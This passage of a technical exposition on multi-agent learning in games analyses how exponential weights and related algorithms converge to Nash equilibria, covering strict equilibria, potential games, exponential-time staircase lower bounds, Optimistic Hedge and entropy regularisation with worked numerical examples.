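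However, the equilibrium of that network, with everyone on the congestible road, is not strict. If the other 999 drivers take this road, the last driver has a delay of 1 on either road. The delay a driver saves by taking the congestible road is roughly the share of drivers on the fixed road, so it goes to zero as play converges. For identical drivers using exponential weights, the probability of choosing the fixed road should therefore fall only like $1/(\gamma t)$. The theorem doesn't explain the speed reported for this game. The Battle of the Sexes is a cleaner test because its pure equilibria are strict.

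### Only strict equilibria are stable under noisy feedback

An equilibrium is stable if play that starts close enough stays close, and attracting if play that starts close enough converges to it, in both cases with probability arbitrarily close to 1. In *Survival of the strictest*, Giannou and colleagues prove that, with suitable schedules, a Nash equilibrium has both properties if and only if it is strict. This holds under pure-payoff and bandit feedback, for exponential weights and many other regularisers, in all games except those with coincidental payoff ties. Evolutionary game theorists had long known the same equivalence for the noiseless replicator equation.

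The paper shows that strict equilibria are stable by tracking a divergence between the current strategies and the equilibrium instead of the leads. Under bandit feedback, the argument requires both $\sum_n\gamma_n\varepsilon_n$ and $\sum_n\gamma_n^2/\varepsilon_n$ to be finite. Steps of $n^{-p}$ with $p$ slightly above 2/3 and exploration of $n^{-r}$ with $r$ slightly above 1/3 meet both conditions, but constant steps don't. The later paper on rates removed this restriction.

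As in matching pennies, sampled payoffs keep changing the odds between the actions a player mixes, and one such change is enough to prove that mixed equilibria are unstable. With some positive probability, a player's log-odds between two of these actions jump by at least $\gamma\beta$ for a fixed $\beta>0$, which takes play out of any small enough neighbourhood of the equilibrium. Play therefore can't stay in such a neighbourhood with probability close to 1.

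At the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game, a friend who observes pure payoffs finds that A's payoff is either 1 higher than B's or 0.6 lower. With a step size of 0.1, the friend's probability of going to A moves in the first round from 0.375 to 0.399 or 0.361, respectively.

The argument shows that play can't reliably stay near a mixed equilibrium, but it doesn't rule out that a run occasionally converges to one when the steps shrink. The argument also depends on noise, and with full information some modified algorithms converge to mixed equilibria in zero-sum games. Pure equilibria that aren't strict, like the one in Pigou's network, occur only in games with payoff ties, so the equivalence doesn't cover them.

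A strict equilibrium can also be worse for every player than another equilibrium. Both friends going to the worse café, B, is as stable as both going to the better one, A. With full information, identical friends end up at B whenever they start with a probability of choosing A below 0.375.

### Adding momentum

Near a strict equilibrium the payoff signal points the same way in almost every round, so a player can gain speed by building up momentum. Lotidis and colleagues took this idea from Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, a fast algorithm for minimising convex functions. Their rule keeps a second running total $P_i$, which starts at zero:

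$$P_i(t+1) = P_i(t) + \gamma\hat v_i(t), \qquad Y_i(t+1) = Y_i(t) + \gamma P_i(t+1), \qquad x_i(t) = \Lambda_i(Y_i(t)).$$

With a constant margin $c$, the second total grows linearly and the lead quadratically. Under full information, the distance from a strict equilibrium after $T$ rounds is therefore at most a constant times $e^{-c\gamma^2T(T-1)/2}$. With a margin of 1, a step of 0.1 and equal starting scores, the worse action's probability falls to one in a million after about 52 rounds, instead of 138 with ordinary exponential weights.

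Nesterov's method also has a friction term that gradually slows the momentum. In continuous time, a friction coefficient $r$ divides the exponent of the convergence rate by $r+1$, so the usual value of 3 would reduce the exponent to a quarter. Lotidis and colleagues therefore set friction to zero.

With noisy feedback, the exponent remains quadratic in $T$ with high probability if the steps are small enough and, in the bandit case, exploration is proportional to $1/n^r$ for $r$ between 0 and 1/2. But the noise subtracts lower-order terms that shrink slowly relative to the main one. At $T=1{,}000$ and $\gamma=0.1$, they reduce the guaranteed exponent by about 26% with pure payoffs and about 44% with bandit feedback.

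In simulations, the accelerated rule converged faster than exponential weights in a zero-sum game with a strict equilibrium and in the congestion game with 100 drivers, where the fixed delay of 1.1 makes the equilibrium strict. Both algorithms did worse with bandit feedback than with pure payoffs.

The player loses its regret guarantee in exchange for the extra speed, because the second total gives old payoffs more weight than recent ones. Suppose action A pays 1 for 1,000 rounds while B pays 0, and then they swap. Exponential weights switches to B after another 1,000 rounds, but the accelerated rule takes about 2,414. By then the accelerated player has earned about 1,000, while always playing B would have earned 2,414. If this example is scaled up to longer runs, the regret grows in proportion to $T$ for any fixed step size.

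## How exponential weights behaves in potential games

In a potential game, whenever one player deviates, the change in a single function $\phi$ equals that player's gain, so players who each pursue their own payoff are all in effect trying to increase $\phi$. This makes it possible to prove that the strategies themselves converge from almost any starting point, even when players see only their own payoffs. Convergence can take a very long time, though.

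### Why the potential rises

Under the replicator equation, the rate of change of the potential has a simple form. The derivative of $\phi$ with respect to $x_{ia}$ differs from $v_{ia}(x)$ only by an amount that is the same for all of player $i$'s actions. This amount drops out because the changes in a player's probabilities sum to zero. Hence

$$\dot\phi = \sum_i\sum_a v_{ia}(x)\,\dot x_{ia} = \sum_i\sum_a x_{ia}v_{ia}(x)\big(v_{ia}(x)-u_i(x)\big) = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}_{x_i}\big(v_i(x)\big).$$

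A variance is never negative, so the potential never falls. It stays constant only at profiles where each player's used actions all have the same expected payoff. Heliou and colleagues call these profiles restricted equilibria, because they would be Nash equilibria if the unused actions didn't exist. They include every pure profile, since each player then uses only one action.

Finite steps need a little more care. If one player updates while the others stay put, taking logarithms of the update rule gives

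$$\gamma\sum_a \Delta x_{ia}\, v_{ia} = \sum_a \Delta x_{ia}\,\ln\frac{x_{ia}(t+1)}{x_{ia}(t)} \;\ge\; \|\Delta x_i\|_1^2,$$

where $\Delta x_i = x_i(t+1)-x_i(t)$. The middle expression is the sum of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences between the old and new strategies, and Pinsker's inequality bounds each of them below by half the right-hand side. Players who take turns therefore raise the potential at any step size.

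When everyone moves at once, each player responds to strategies that the others are just abandoning. If $L$ limits how fast the gradient of $\phi$ can change, the resulting error is at most $\tfrac L2\sum_i\|\Delta x_i\|_1^2$, so

$$\phi(x(t+1)) - \phi(x(t)) \;\ge\; \Big(\frac1\gamma - \frac L2\Big)\sum_i\|\Delta x_i\|_1^2.$$

The bracket is positive for $\gamma<2/L$, and it is at least $1/(2\gamma)$ when $\gamma\le 1/L$, the condition that Anagnostides and colleagues use. With payoffs in $[0,1]$, $L$ is at most $(N-1)/2$, so the regret-tuned step of 0.043 satisfies $\gamma\le 1/L$ in games with up to 47 players.

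Because the potential is bounded, the squared movements have a finite sum and the movement per round goes to zero. A generic game, meaning one where small payoff changes neither create nor destroy equilibria, has only finitely many restricted equilibria, so play approaches a single one. With full information and a constant step, a limit of play is always a Nash equilibrium.

### Two starts, two cafés

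In the coordination game $L$ is 0.4, so a step of 1 is safely small. Suppose both friends have full information, the second starts with probability 0.2 of going to café A, and the first starts with probability 0.6 or 0.5.

| Round | Start (0.6, 0.2): probabilities of A | Potential | Start (0.5, 0.2): probabilities of A | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60, 0.20 | 0.312 | 0.50, 0.20 | 0.340 |
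| 2 | 0.53, 0.26 | 0.347 | 0.43, 0.23 | 0.362 |
| 4 | 0.46, 0.35 | 0.372 | 0.33, 0.25 | 0.384 |
| 6 | 0.46, 0.42 | 0.381 | 0.25, 0.21 | 0.409 |
| 8 | 0.51, 0.49 | 0.400 | 0.16, 0.14 | 0.457 |
| 10 | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.470 | 0.08, 0.07 | 0.520 |
| 15 | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.958 | 0.005, 0.005 | 0.594 |

In both runs the friends first move towards each other. In the first run, the second friend has moved far enough towards A by round 5 to make A the first friend's better choice, and both end up at A. In the second run, the first friend moves away from A too quickly for this to happen. The potential rises in every round of both runs, but the second run ends at 0.6, the lower of the two peaks, even though it starts with the higher potential.

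Play rarely converges to mixed equilibria in potential games. According to Heliou and colleagues, Mehta and co-authors proved that a linearised version of exponential weights reaches a pure equilibrium from almost every starting point in generic two-player coordination games.

### Convergence with noisy payoff vectors

Heliou and colleagues consider players who see the pure payoff vector plus an error $\xi_i(t)$. The error has mean zero given the history, and large errors are rare, in the sense that for some $q>2$ and some constant $A$

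$$\Pr\big(\|\xi_i(t)\|_\infty^2 \ge z \,\big|\, \text{history}\big) \le \frac{A}{z^q}.$$

If the step sizes are proportional to $1/t^\beta$ with $1/q<\beta\le1$ and the players don't explore, play converges to a Nash equilibrium with probability 1 in every generic potential game, whatever the initial scores. If the limit is pure and $\beta<1$, each player's probability of playing its equilibrium action is eventually at least $1-b\,e^{-ct^{1-\beta}}$ for some positive $b$ and $c$.

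The upper limit on $\beta$ makes the steps add up to infinity, so no initial score can favor an action forever. The lower limit makes the steps shrink fast enough that rare large errors lose their influence. Players who see the pure payoffs exactly have bounded noise, which satisfies the condition for every $q$, so any $\beta$ between 0 and 1 works.

The theorem allows a mixed limit. Heliou and colleagues add that the limit is pure with probability 1 if the noise pushes play in every direction, because mixed equilibria are unstable. In the café game, this noise comes from the friends' random draws.

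The theorem does not cover a constant step ($\beta=0$), and the potential argument fails there. Because the logit map is curved, random changes in the scores shift the average strategy by an amount of order $\gamma^2$, sometimes in a direction that lowers the potential. D'Andrea and colleagues note that the payoff in potential games then need not rise even on average. They use a different argument to prove that with constant steps, which may differ between players, play in any strong coordination game converges to one of the strict equilibria with probability 1. The café game is a strong coordination game, but no comparable theorem covers potential games in general, and D'Andrea and colleagues leave the bandit case open.

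### Bandit feedback with fixed exploration

With a fixed exploration factor $\varepsilon>0$, no importance-weighted estimate exceeds $K/\varepsilon$, so the noise is bounded and the previous theorem applies almost directly. For step sizes proportional to $1/t^\beta$ with any $0<\beta\le1$, play converges with probability 1 to a $\delta$-equilibrium, where $\delta$ goes to zero as $\varepsilon$ does.

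With payoffs in $[0,1]$, $\delta$ is at most $\varepsilon$. At the limit, the logit part of each player's strategy uses only best replies to the others' actual play, so a player can gain only by giving up its exploration. For the two friends with $\varepsilon=0.1$, each gets 0.904 when play settles at café A. Either friend would get 0.95 by always going to A while the other kept exploring, so the limit is a 0.046-equilibrium.

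### Exploration that shrinks

To reach an exact equilibrium the exploration has to fade, but slowly enough to keep the noise under control. Heliou and colleagues take steps proportional to $1/t^\beta$ with $\tfrac12<\beta\le1$ and an exploration factor $\varepsilon_t$ that decreases to zero and satisfies

$$\frac{\gamma_t}{\varepsilon_t^2}\to0, \qquad \sum_t\frac{\gamma_t^2}{\varepsilon_t}<\infty, \qquad \frac{\varepsilon_t-\varepsilon_{t+1}}{\gamma_t}\to0.$$

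Play then converges to a Nash equilibrium with probability 1 in every generic potential game.

The conference paper and *Apprentissage dans le cas bandit sur des jeux de potentiel* (Héliou, Cohen and Mertikopoulos, 2018), a short French summary, print the third condition with $\gamma_t^2$ in the denominator. No schedule can satisfy that version together with the second condition, because it would force $\varepsilon_t$ below a multiple of $t^{1-2\beta}$, and then $\gamma_t^2/\varepsilon_t$ would be at least of order $1/t$, whose sum is infinite. The poster by Heliou and colleagues for the same work has $\gamma_t$, as above.

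The next table gives the purpose of each condition, and what it requires when $\gamma_t$ is proportional to $t^{-\beta}$ and $\varepsilon_t$ to $t^{-r}$.

| Condition | Purpose | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma_t/\varepsilon_t^2\to0$ | Scores can jump by $\gamma_tK/\varepsilon_t$. The error from the curvature of the logit map, of the order of the jump squared, must be small relative to the step | $r<\beta/2$ |
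| $\sum\gamma_t^2/\varepsilon_t<\infty$ | The estimates have variance of order $1/\varepsilon_t$. The noise accumulated over all rounds must have finite variance | $r<2\beta-1$ |
| $(\varepsilon_t-\varepsilon_{t+1})/\gamma_t\to0$ | Lowering the exploration moves the strategies by itself. This movement must be small relative to what the players learn | $\beta<1+r$, which always holds |

Heliou and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs of 1,000 rounds each with $\gamma_t=0.05\,t^{-2/3}$ and $\varepsilon_t=0.1\,t^{-1/4}$, a schedule that meets all three conditions. Here $r=1/4$, and both limits on $r$ equal $1/3$. With larger steps, $\varepsilon_t$ must fade more slowly. For instance, $\beta=0.6$ requires $r$ to stay below 0.2.

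The schedule is slow. Its first 1,000 step sizes add up to only 1.4, so an action that pays 1 more than another in every round has odds of about 4 to 1 by then. Bringing the worse action's logit probability down to one in a million takes about 800,000 rounds, and the players still explore 0.3% of the time at that point. The first condition also takes effect late, because the ratio $\gamma_t/\varepsilon_t^2$ equals $5t^{-1/6}$, which doesn't fall below 0.1 until round 16 billion. The theorem therefore does little to explain convergence in a run of ordinary length.

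Heliou and colleagues conjecture that the conditions are stricter than necessary, and a later result suggests the same. Mertikopoulos, Hsieh and Cevher (2022), in *A unified stochastic approximation framework for learning in games*, find that $r<\beta/2$ alone is enough for the scores to follow their continuous-time limit. But their convergence theorem for potential games requires the potential's maxima to lie in the interior, where every player mixes over all actions, so it doesn't cover pure equilibria.

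### How the proof works, and where large variance breaks it

The proof uses stochastic approximation, which treats a noisy recursion with shrinking steps as an inexact solution of a differential equation, here the replicator equation. It measures time by the sum of the steps so far. For any time t and length T, one can compare actual play from t to t + T with the solution of the replicator equation that starts from the strategies at time t. Play is an asymptotic pseudotrajectory of the equation if, for every fixed T, the largest difference between the two over this interval goes to zero as t grows.

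Once play has this property, a theorem of Benaïm implies that it converges to a connected set of rest points of the replicator equation, because the potential increases along the equation except at rest points. A generic game has only finitely many rest points, so play converges to one of them. This limit must be a Nash equilibrium because, as under full information, the score of a better unused action would overtake the others. With fixed exploration, a slightly altered replicator equation replaces the original.

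The delicate step is to show that the noise averages out. A stretch of length $S$ in the new time contains about $S/\gamma_t$ rounds. Under bandit feedback with exploration, each round adds noise with variance of order $\gamma_t^2/\varepsilon_t$ to a score, so the total variance is of order $S\gamma_t/\varepsilon_t$, which goes to zero. Without exploration, $1/x_{ia}(t)$ replaces $1/\varepsilon_t$. As play approaches a pure strategy, $1/x_{ia}(t)$ for the other actions grows exponentially in the sum of the steps, much faster than $\gamma_t$ shrinks.

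A single unlucky draw can then reverse a large lead, which is also why plain Exp3 can have large regret. Benaïm's general theory assumes bounded variance. Heliou and colleagues extend it to variance that grows at a controlled rate, using Burkholder's inequality, which bounds the largest value of a running sum of mean-zero errors in terms of the sum of their squares. Their extension still needs some exploration in every round.

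### Old scores can delay equilibrium exponentially

None of these theorems bounds the number of rounds. Anagnostides and colleagues construct games in which two players with $K$ actions each receive identical payoffs, and exponential weights, even with full information, needs $2^{\Omega(K\log K)}$ rounds to get from a uniform mixture to a $\delta$-equilibrium, where $\delta$ is one over a polynomial in $K$. The result holds for a constant step size and for step sizes $1/t^\alpha$ with $\alpha<1$ that rescale the whole sum of payoffs. It also covers every regulariser that treats all actions alike, including projection and the Tsallis entropy.

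A staircase version of the construction is small enough to follow by hand. Both players get the payoff in the table.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

From every cell on the staircase except the last, exactly one player can gain by moving to the next cell. Suppose the players always choose the action with the highest score, as exponential weights does in the limit of large steps. Suppose also that the scores of columns 2 and 3 start ten points below that of column 1.

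1. Column 2 pays 1 more than column 1 against row 1, so the column player switches to it after 10 rounds.
2. Row 2 now pays 3 and row 1 pays 2. But row 1 earned 10 points in the first phase and row 2 earned none, so the row player switches only after another 10 rounds.
3. Column 3 now pays 4 and column 2 pays 3. Column 2 has earned 2 in each of the first 20 rounds and column 3 nothing, so the switch takes 40 rounds.
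4. Row 3 now pays 5 and row 2 pays 4. Row 2 earned 3 in each of the 50 rounds spent in column 2, so row 3 needs 150 rounds to catch up.

The players reach the best cell after 210 rounds. On a longer staircase, phase $k$ lasts $k-1$ times as long as the previous two phases combined. Reaching the best cell takes 5,520 rounds with four actions per player, about 292,000 with five, and about 25.5 million with six. The next action always gains 1 point per round on the current one, but it first has to make up everything the current one earned before the next one became useful.

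Exponential weights with small or shrinking steps mixes between actions, which could let the players skip ahead on the path. Anagnostides and colleagues show that this doesn't happen. With steps $1/t^\alpha$, moving from one action to the next takes about $t^\alpha$ rounds, while the other player takes a number of rounds proportional to $t$ to react, so each switch finishes long before the next begins. Instead of the ten-point handicap, their game uses an extra row and column with negative payoffs to keep the players at the start of the path.

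All this is compatible with low regret, because regret is measured against the single action that would have earned the most so far, and the player is staying with that action.

### Stalling away from equilibrium

During the fourth phase, the row player hardly changes its strategy for 150 rounds, although it could gain 1 in every round by switching. Anagnostides and colleagues describe an even simpler case, in which a player sees the payoffs $(1,0)$ for $t$ rounds and then $(0,1)$. When the payoffs change, the player's strategy barely moves, although it is now close to the worst possible one. Exponential weights takes about another $t$ rounds to switch.

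In a potential game, therefore, neither a flat plot of the strategies nor a potential that has stopped rising is evidence of equilibrium. The useful check is how much each player could gain by deviating, which takes one payoff vector per player to compute.

Projected gradient ascent doesn't have this problem. In each round it adds the payoff vector to the current strategy and projects the result back onto the mixed strategies. Because it keeps no scores, small movement implies a small gain from deviating, and it needs on the order of $1/\delta^2$ rounds to reach a $\delta$-equilibrium. The version described earlier, which projects accumulated scores, is as slow as exponential weights in the worst case.

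Some algorithms also have polynomial guarantees under weaker feedback. Dong, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Convergence to Nash Equilibrium and No-regret Guarantee in (Markov) Potential Games*, combine exploration with a method that moves towards the current best reply. Under bandit feedback, the players' possible gains from deviating, summed over rounds, are of order $T^{4/5}$. *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (2026) gives an algorithm for symmetric congestion games in which drivers see the delay on each road they use. Its last-iterate bounds are polynomial in the numbers of players and roads.

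### An upper bound when players update lazily

Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that if players take turns and update lazily, play reaches a $2\delta$-equilibrium within $\exp(O(1/\delta^2))$ rounds under any low-regret rule. In each turn, a lazy player computes the strategy its rule proposes, but adopts it only if that raises its current payoff by at least $\delta$.

Every update raises the potential by at least $\delta$, so there are at most of order $1/\delta$ updates. It remains to bound the wait between them. Suppose the last update came in round $T_k$ and some player could still gain more than $2\delta$ with an action $b$. As long as nobody updates, the proposals gain less than $\delta$, so their regret against $b$ grows by at least $\delta$ per round. At round $T_k$ this regret was at least $-T_k$, since payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Low regret keeps it from rising far above zero,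 so the wait is at most about $T_k/\delta$ rounds, and

$$T_{k+1}\le T_k\Big(1+O\big(\tfrac1\delta\big)\Big).$$

Multiplying order $1/\delta$ such factors gives the bound. As on the staircase, the wait comes from a backlog of up to $T_k$ points, which a player reduces by $\delta$ per round. The lower-bound construction also applies to lazy players who take turns, so laziness does not remove the exponential wait.

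Convergence can take even longer with more players. Anagnostides and colleagues construct potential games with $N$ players and two actions each in which fictitious play, the limit of exponential weights as the step size grows, takes $2^{\Omega(2^N)}$ rounds. Whether exponential weights can be this slow with small steps is an open question.

The exponential local rate near a strict equilibrium applies only once the equilibrium actions have the highest scores, so it doesn't conflict with any of the above. On the five-action staircase, scaled so that the best cell pays 1, the margin at the equilibrium is 1/9. With a step of 0.1, the odds of a wrong action halve about every 62 rounds, but only after the roughly 292,000 rounds it takes to climb the staircase. The bound of Heliou and colleagues includes this delay only through its constant $b$.

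### Symmetric games with two actions

A game with two players and two actions each is too small to contain a long staircase. *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic* (Wang, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) works out every case for symmetric games, in which swapping the players' roles changes nothing. Both players have full information and use the same constant step.

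Let $g_1$ be the first action's advantage over the second when the opponent plays the first action, and $g_2$ its advantage when the opponent plays the second. In the café game, $g_1=1$ and $g_2=-0.6$. In the game where two drivers choose between roads, $g_1=-40$ and $g_2=10$. All these games are potential games because, as the players take turns switching actions around the four cells, the switching player's gains are $-g_1$, $-g_2$, $g_2$ and $g_1$, which add up to zero. The table omits ties and starting points from which play never moves.

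| Game | Start | Play converges to | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g_1$ and $g_2$ have the same sign | any | the dominant action, exponentially fast | any |
| Coordination, $g_1>0>g_2$ | both players prefer the same action | that action for both, exponentially fast | any |
| Coordination | the players prefer different actions | a pure or the mixed equilibrium | $\gamma<8/(\lvert g_1\rvert+\lvert g_2\rvert)$ |
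| Roads, $g_1<0<g_2$ | the players prefer different actions | different actions, exponentially fast | any |
| Roads | both prefer the same action, with different strategies | different actions | any |
| Roads | identical strategies | the mixed equilibrium | $\gamma<8/(\lvert g_1\rvert+\lvert g_2\rvert)$ |

A player prefers an action here if it has a higher payoff against the other's current strategy. The step limit comes from the slope of the logit map. A change of 1 in the log-odds changes a probability by at most 1/4, so identical drivers correct an error in their log-odds by at most $\gamma(|g_1|+|g_2|)/4$ times its size. The error shrinks if this factor is below 2. For these games, the limit equals $2/L$, the largest step at which the potential argument works.

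The limit is 5 for the café game and 0.16 for the drivers, which is well below the step of 0.5 in the chaotic run. When the drivers start with different strategies, the hard part of the proof is showing that they switch roads together only finitely often.

Wang and colleagues apply the result to two banks that compete for borrowers. Each chooses between a low credit-score threshold with a high interest rate and a high threshold with a low rate. The banks face identical incentives, but depending on the payoffs, they can end up with the same policy or opposite ones.

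## Changing the algorithm to reach mixed equilibria in zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, exponential weights brings the players' average strategies close to equilibrium, but their current strategies circle a mixed equilibrium or drift away from it. Users who can't work with the averages need a different algorithm. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is unclear how to average strategies stored as neural networks. Users who play for real while still learning also need a different algorithm, because the distance between their current strategies and equilibrium matters in every round.

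### How a forecast reverses the outward drift

Optimistic Hedge, which counts the latest payoff vector twice, lowers regret in self-play and also damps the cycle. The divergence from equilibrium is a convex function $F$ of the scores. A step of ordinary exponential weights is tangent to the surface of constant $F$ at its starting point, so it can't lower $F$. Now suppose the players could use the payoff vectors of the strategies they are about to reach:

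$$Y(t+1) = Y(t) + \gamma\, v\big(\Lambda(Y(t+1))\big).$$

This step is tangent to the surface at its end point. A convex function never lies below its tangent plane, so $F(Y(t)) \ge F(Y(t+1))$, and the divergence can't rise. Players can't see payoffs in advance, but Optimistic Hedge approximates this step by playing $\Lambda(Y(t)+\gamma v(t-1))$ in round $t$, which is almost $\Lambda(Y(t+1))$ if payoffs change slowly. It then updates its scores with the payoffs of that strategy.

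Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, ordinary exponential weights multiplies the divergence by about $1+\gamma^2$ per round. For Optimistic Hedge, the linearised recursion gives a factor of $\tfrac12\big(1+\sqrt{1-4\gamma^2}\big)$, which is about $1-\gamma^2$ for small $\gamma$. In the earlier run with $\gamma = 0.5$, starting from Heads probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the divergence rose from 0.020 to 0.090 by round 8. With Optimistic Hedge, it rises to 0.044 in round 3, because the first forecasts are poor at such a large step, then falls to 0.010 by round 8 and 0.001 by round 12.

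A step size tuned for regret is far too small to reach a mixed equilibrium quickly. With $\gamma = 0.012$, the distance from equilibrium takes almost 10,000 rounds to halve, compared with about 87 rounds with $\gamma = 1/8$.

### A linear rate that depends on the game

Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that the current strategies of Optimistic Hedge converge if the game has only one equilibrium. This condition is mild, because a payoff table drawn from a continuous distribution meets it with probability 1. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization*, then proved a convergence rate for any constant step size up to $1/8$ when payoffs lie between −1 and 1.

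Write $z(t) = \Lambda(Y(t))$ for the strategies without the forecast, and let KL be the Kullback–Leibler divergence added over both players. The proof follows

$$\Theta(t) = \mathrm{KL}(x^*, z(t)) + \tfrac1{16}\,\mathrm{KL}(z(t), x(t-1)),$$

which satisfies

$$\Theta(t+1) \le \Theta(t) - \tfrac{15}{16}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(z(t+1),x(t)) + \mathrm{KL}(x(t),z(t))\Big).$$

Every movement lowers $\Theta$, so it remains to show that players away from equilibrium have to move. Far from equilibrium, the bracket is at least a constant times $\gamma^2\,\mathrm{KL}(x^*,z(t+1))^2$, which makes the divergence fall like $1/t$. Close to equilibrium, the bound is linear in the divergence instead of quadratic, so the divergence shrinks by at least a fixed factor per round. The constant and the factor both depend on the payoff table.

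In a random game with 32 actions per player, Wei and colleagues did observe convergence by a constant factor per round. Larger step sizes converged faster, until the algorithm diverged at a step size of 11. Orabona (2026) proves convergence in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* for a small enough constant step size, without assuming a unique equilibrium, but gives no rate.

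### Why Optimistic Hedge can be arbitrarily slow

The constants can be so small that the rate is little guide to runs of ordinary length. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024) show this in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* with a game where each player has two actions. For a small $s>0$, the two players' payoffs are as follows and sum to 1 in every cell.

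| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1/2 − s, 1/2 + s | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

In equilibrium, the row player chooses Top with probability $1/(1+s)$ and the column player chooses Left with probability $1/(2+2s)$. In each round, Left can do worse than Right by as much as 1 but better by at most $s$, so once the column player favors Right, it takes a long time to switch to Left.

Suppose both players start with even mixtures, $s = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.1$. The figures are approximate.

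1. In the first 150 rounds, the row player still often chooses Bottom, so the column player learns to prefer Right. Left's probability falls to 0.08, and Top's rises above 0.99.
2. Against Top, Left gains only 0.01 per round and needs about 2,500 rounds to catch up. Top pays more than Bottom all this time, and its log-odds grow to almost 70.
3. Around round 2,600 play passes very close to the equilibrium, with a gap of 0.005. From then on Bottom pays more, but Top's lead takes another 2,500 rounds to disappear. Left keeps gaining, and its probability reaches 0.92. The gap is then about 0.4.

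Later cycles are smaller, and play eventually converges. But dividing $s$ by ten makes each of the long phases about ten times longer. So no bound that depends only on the number of actions and rounds can hold for every game and go to zero as the rounds increase. The theorem also covers optimistic rules that apply the quadratic, Tsallis or logarithmic penalty to accumulated scores. Cai, Farina and colleagues conjecture that shrinking the steps won't help. In their simulations, an adaptive step gave smaller cycles that took longer to complete.

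Optimistic gradient ascent adds a forecast to the projected gradient ascent of the previous section. It avoids the problem because it keeps no scores. In every game, its gap is at most a polynomial in $K$ divided by $\sqrt T$.

In self-play with a known payoff table, a program can also compute the gap in each round and keep the pair of strategies with the smallest gap so far. In the run above, it would keep the pair from round 2,600. How quickly the best round of Optimistic Hedge improves in general was an open question in 2024.

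### Playing the average

Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, found a way to make the current strategies of one algorithm equal the average strategies of another. Each player runs a learning rule internally, and in round $t$ does the following:

1. Take the next strategy $x_i(t)$ from the internal rule, but don't play it.
2. Play the running average $\bar x_i(t) = \frac1t\sum_{s\le t}x_i(s)$ and observe the payoff vector $\bar v_i(t)$.
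3. Compute $v_i(t) = t\,\bar v_i(t) - (t-1)\,\bar v_i(t-1)$ and give it to the internal rule.

The last step recovers the payoff vector against the opponent's unplayed strategy. With two players, the payoff vector is linear in the opponent's strategy, so $\bar v_i(t)$ is the average of the unseen vectors up to round $t$. Multiplying by $t$ gives their sum, and subtracting the previous round's sum leaves the vector for round $t$. Suppose player 2's internal rule in matching pennies chooses Heads with probability 0.5 in round 1 and 0.8 in round 2. Player 2 actually plays Heads with the average probabilities, 0.5 and then 0.65, so player 1's expected payoff from Heads is 0 and then 0.3. Player 1 computes $2\times0.3-0=0.6$, which is the expected payoff from Heads against 0.8.

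The internal rules therefore behave as if they were playing each other directly. With Optimistic Hedge inside and a step of $1/2$, the strategies actually played have a gap of at most about $4\ln K/T$ in every round $T$, with no game-dependent constant. For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.001. A player's total shortfall against the best reply in each round is also only of order $\ln K\ln T$.

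The guarantee holds only if both players follow the procedure. Cai, Luo and colleagues suggest that a player track its regret and switch to a standard low-regret rule if the regret grows faster than self-play allows. The method extends to more players only if each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from two-player games. It still computes an average, so it doesn't help when the strategies are neural networks.

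### The entropy penalty and its bias

Another remedy changes the game. Each player gets a bonus of $\tau$ times the entropy of its strategy, and exponential weights on the new payoffs becomes

$$Y_i(t+1) = (1-\gamma\tau)\,Y_i(t) + \gamma\,v_i(t).$$

This is the discounted rule from the section on the logit map, and its rest points are the logit equilibria with $\beta = 1/\tau$. In matching pennies, discounting old payoffs pulls play towards the equilibrium. Near the equilibrium, this pull overcomes the outward drift if $\gamma < 2\tau/(1+\tau^2)$, so the step $\gamma$ must be less than about twice the penalty $\tau$.

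The limit is an equilibrium of the wrong game, but the error is easy to bound. In the new game no player can gain by switching to a pure action, which has zero entropy. So in the original game, no action pays more than the player's own expected payoff plus $\tau$ times its entropy. The entropy is at most $\ln K$, which gives

$$\text{gap} \le 2\tau\ln K.$$

For ten actions and $\tau = 0.01$, this bound is 0.046. The actual error can be much smaller. In the game of the previous example, with $s=0.01$ and the same $\tau$, Left's probability settles at 0.45 instead of 0.495, and the gap is 0.0014.

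The penalty $\tau$ has to shrink for the gap to get near zero. According to Cai, Luo and colleagues, combining forecasts with a constant $\tau$ chosen for a planned number of rounds $T$ gives a gap of order $\log T/T$, but the guarantee covers only the last round. They note that such a guarantee has little value, because players who know $T$ could run any low-regret rule for $T-1$ rounds and play the average in round $T$. The best rate they cite for a gradually shrinking $\tau$ is $T^{-1/4}$.

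### Equilibrium play hides information under bandit feedback

When players see only their own payoffs, the average strategies of Exp3-IX have a gap that shrinks like $T^{-1/2}$. Fiegel and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the players can't observe each other's actions, no method can make the root-mean-square gap of the current strategies shrink faster than $T^{-1/4}$ in every game. The root-mean-square gap is the square root of the average squared gap over many runs.

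Their proof uses games with two actions per player in which each round has a winner. The table gives player 1's probability of winning, where $\theta$ is a small number that may be positive or negative.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1/3 + θ | 2/3 − θ |
| Bottom | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Player 2's equilibrium strategy is an even mixture whatever $\theta$ is. Player 1's is to choose Top with probability $1/(2-6\theta)$, which is 0.59 for $\theta=0.05$ and 0.43 for $\theta=-0.05$, so player 1 has to learn the sign of $\theta$. If player 2 chooses Left with probability $\tfrac12+d$, player 1 wins with probability

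$$\tfrac12 - \tfrac d3 + 2d\theta \;\text{ with Top}, \qquad \tfrac12+\tfrac d3 \;\text{ with Bottom}.$$

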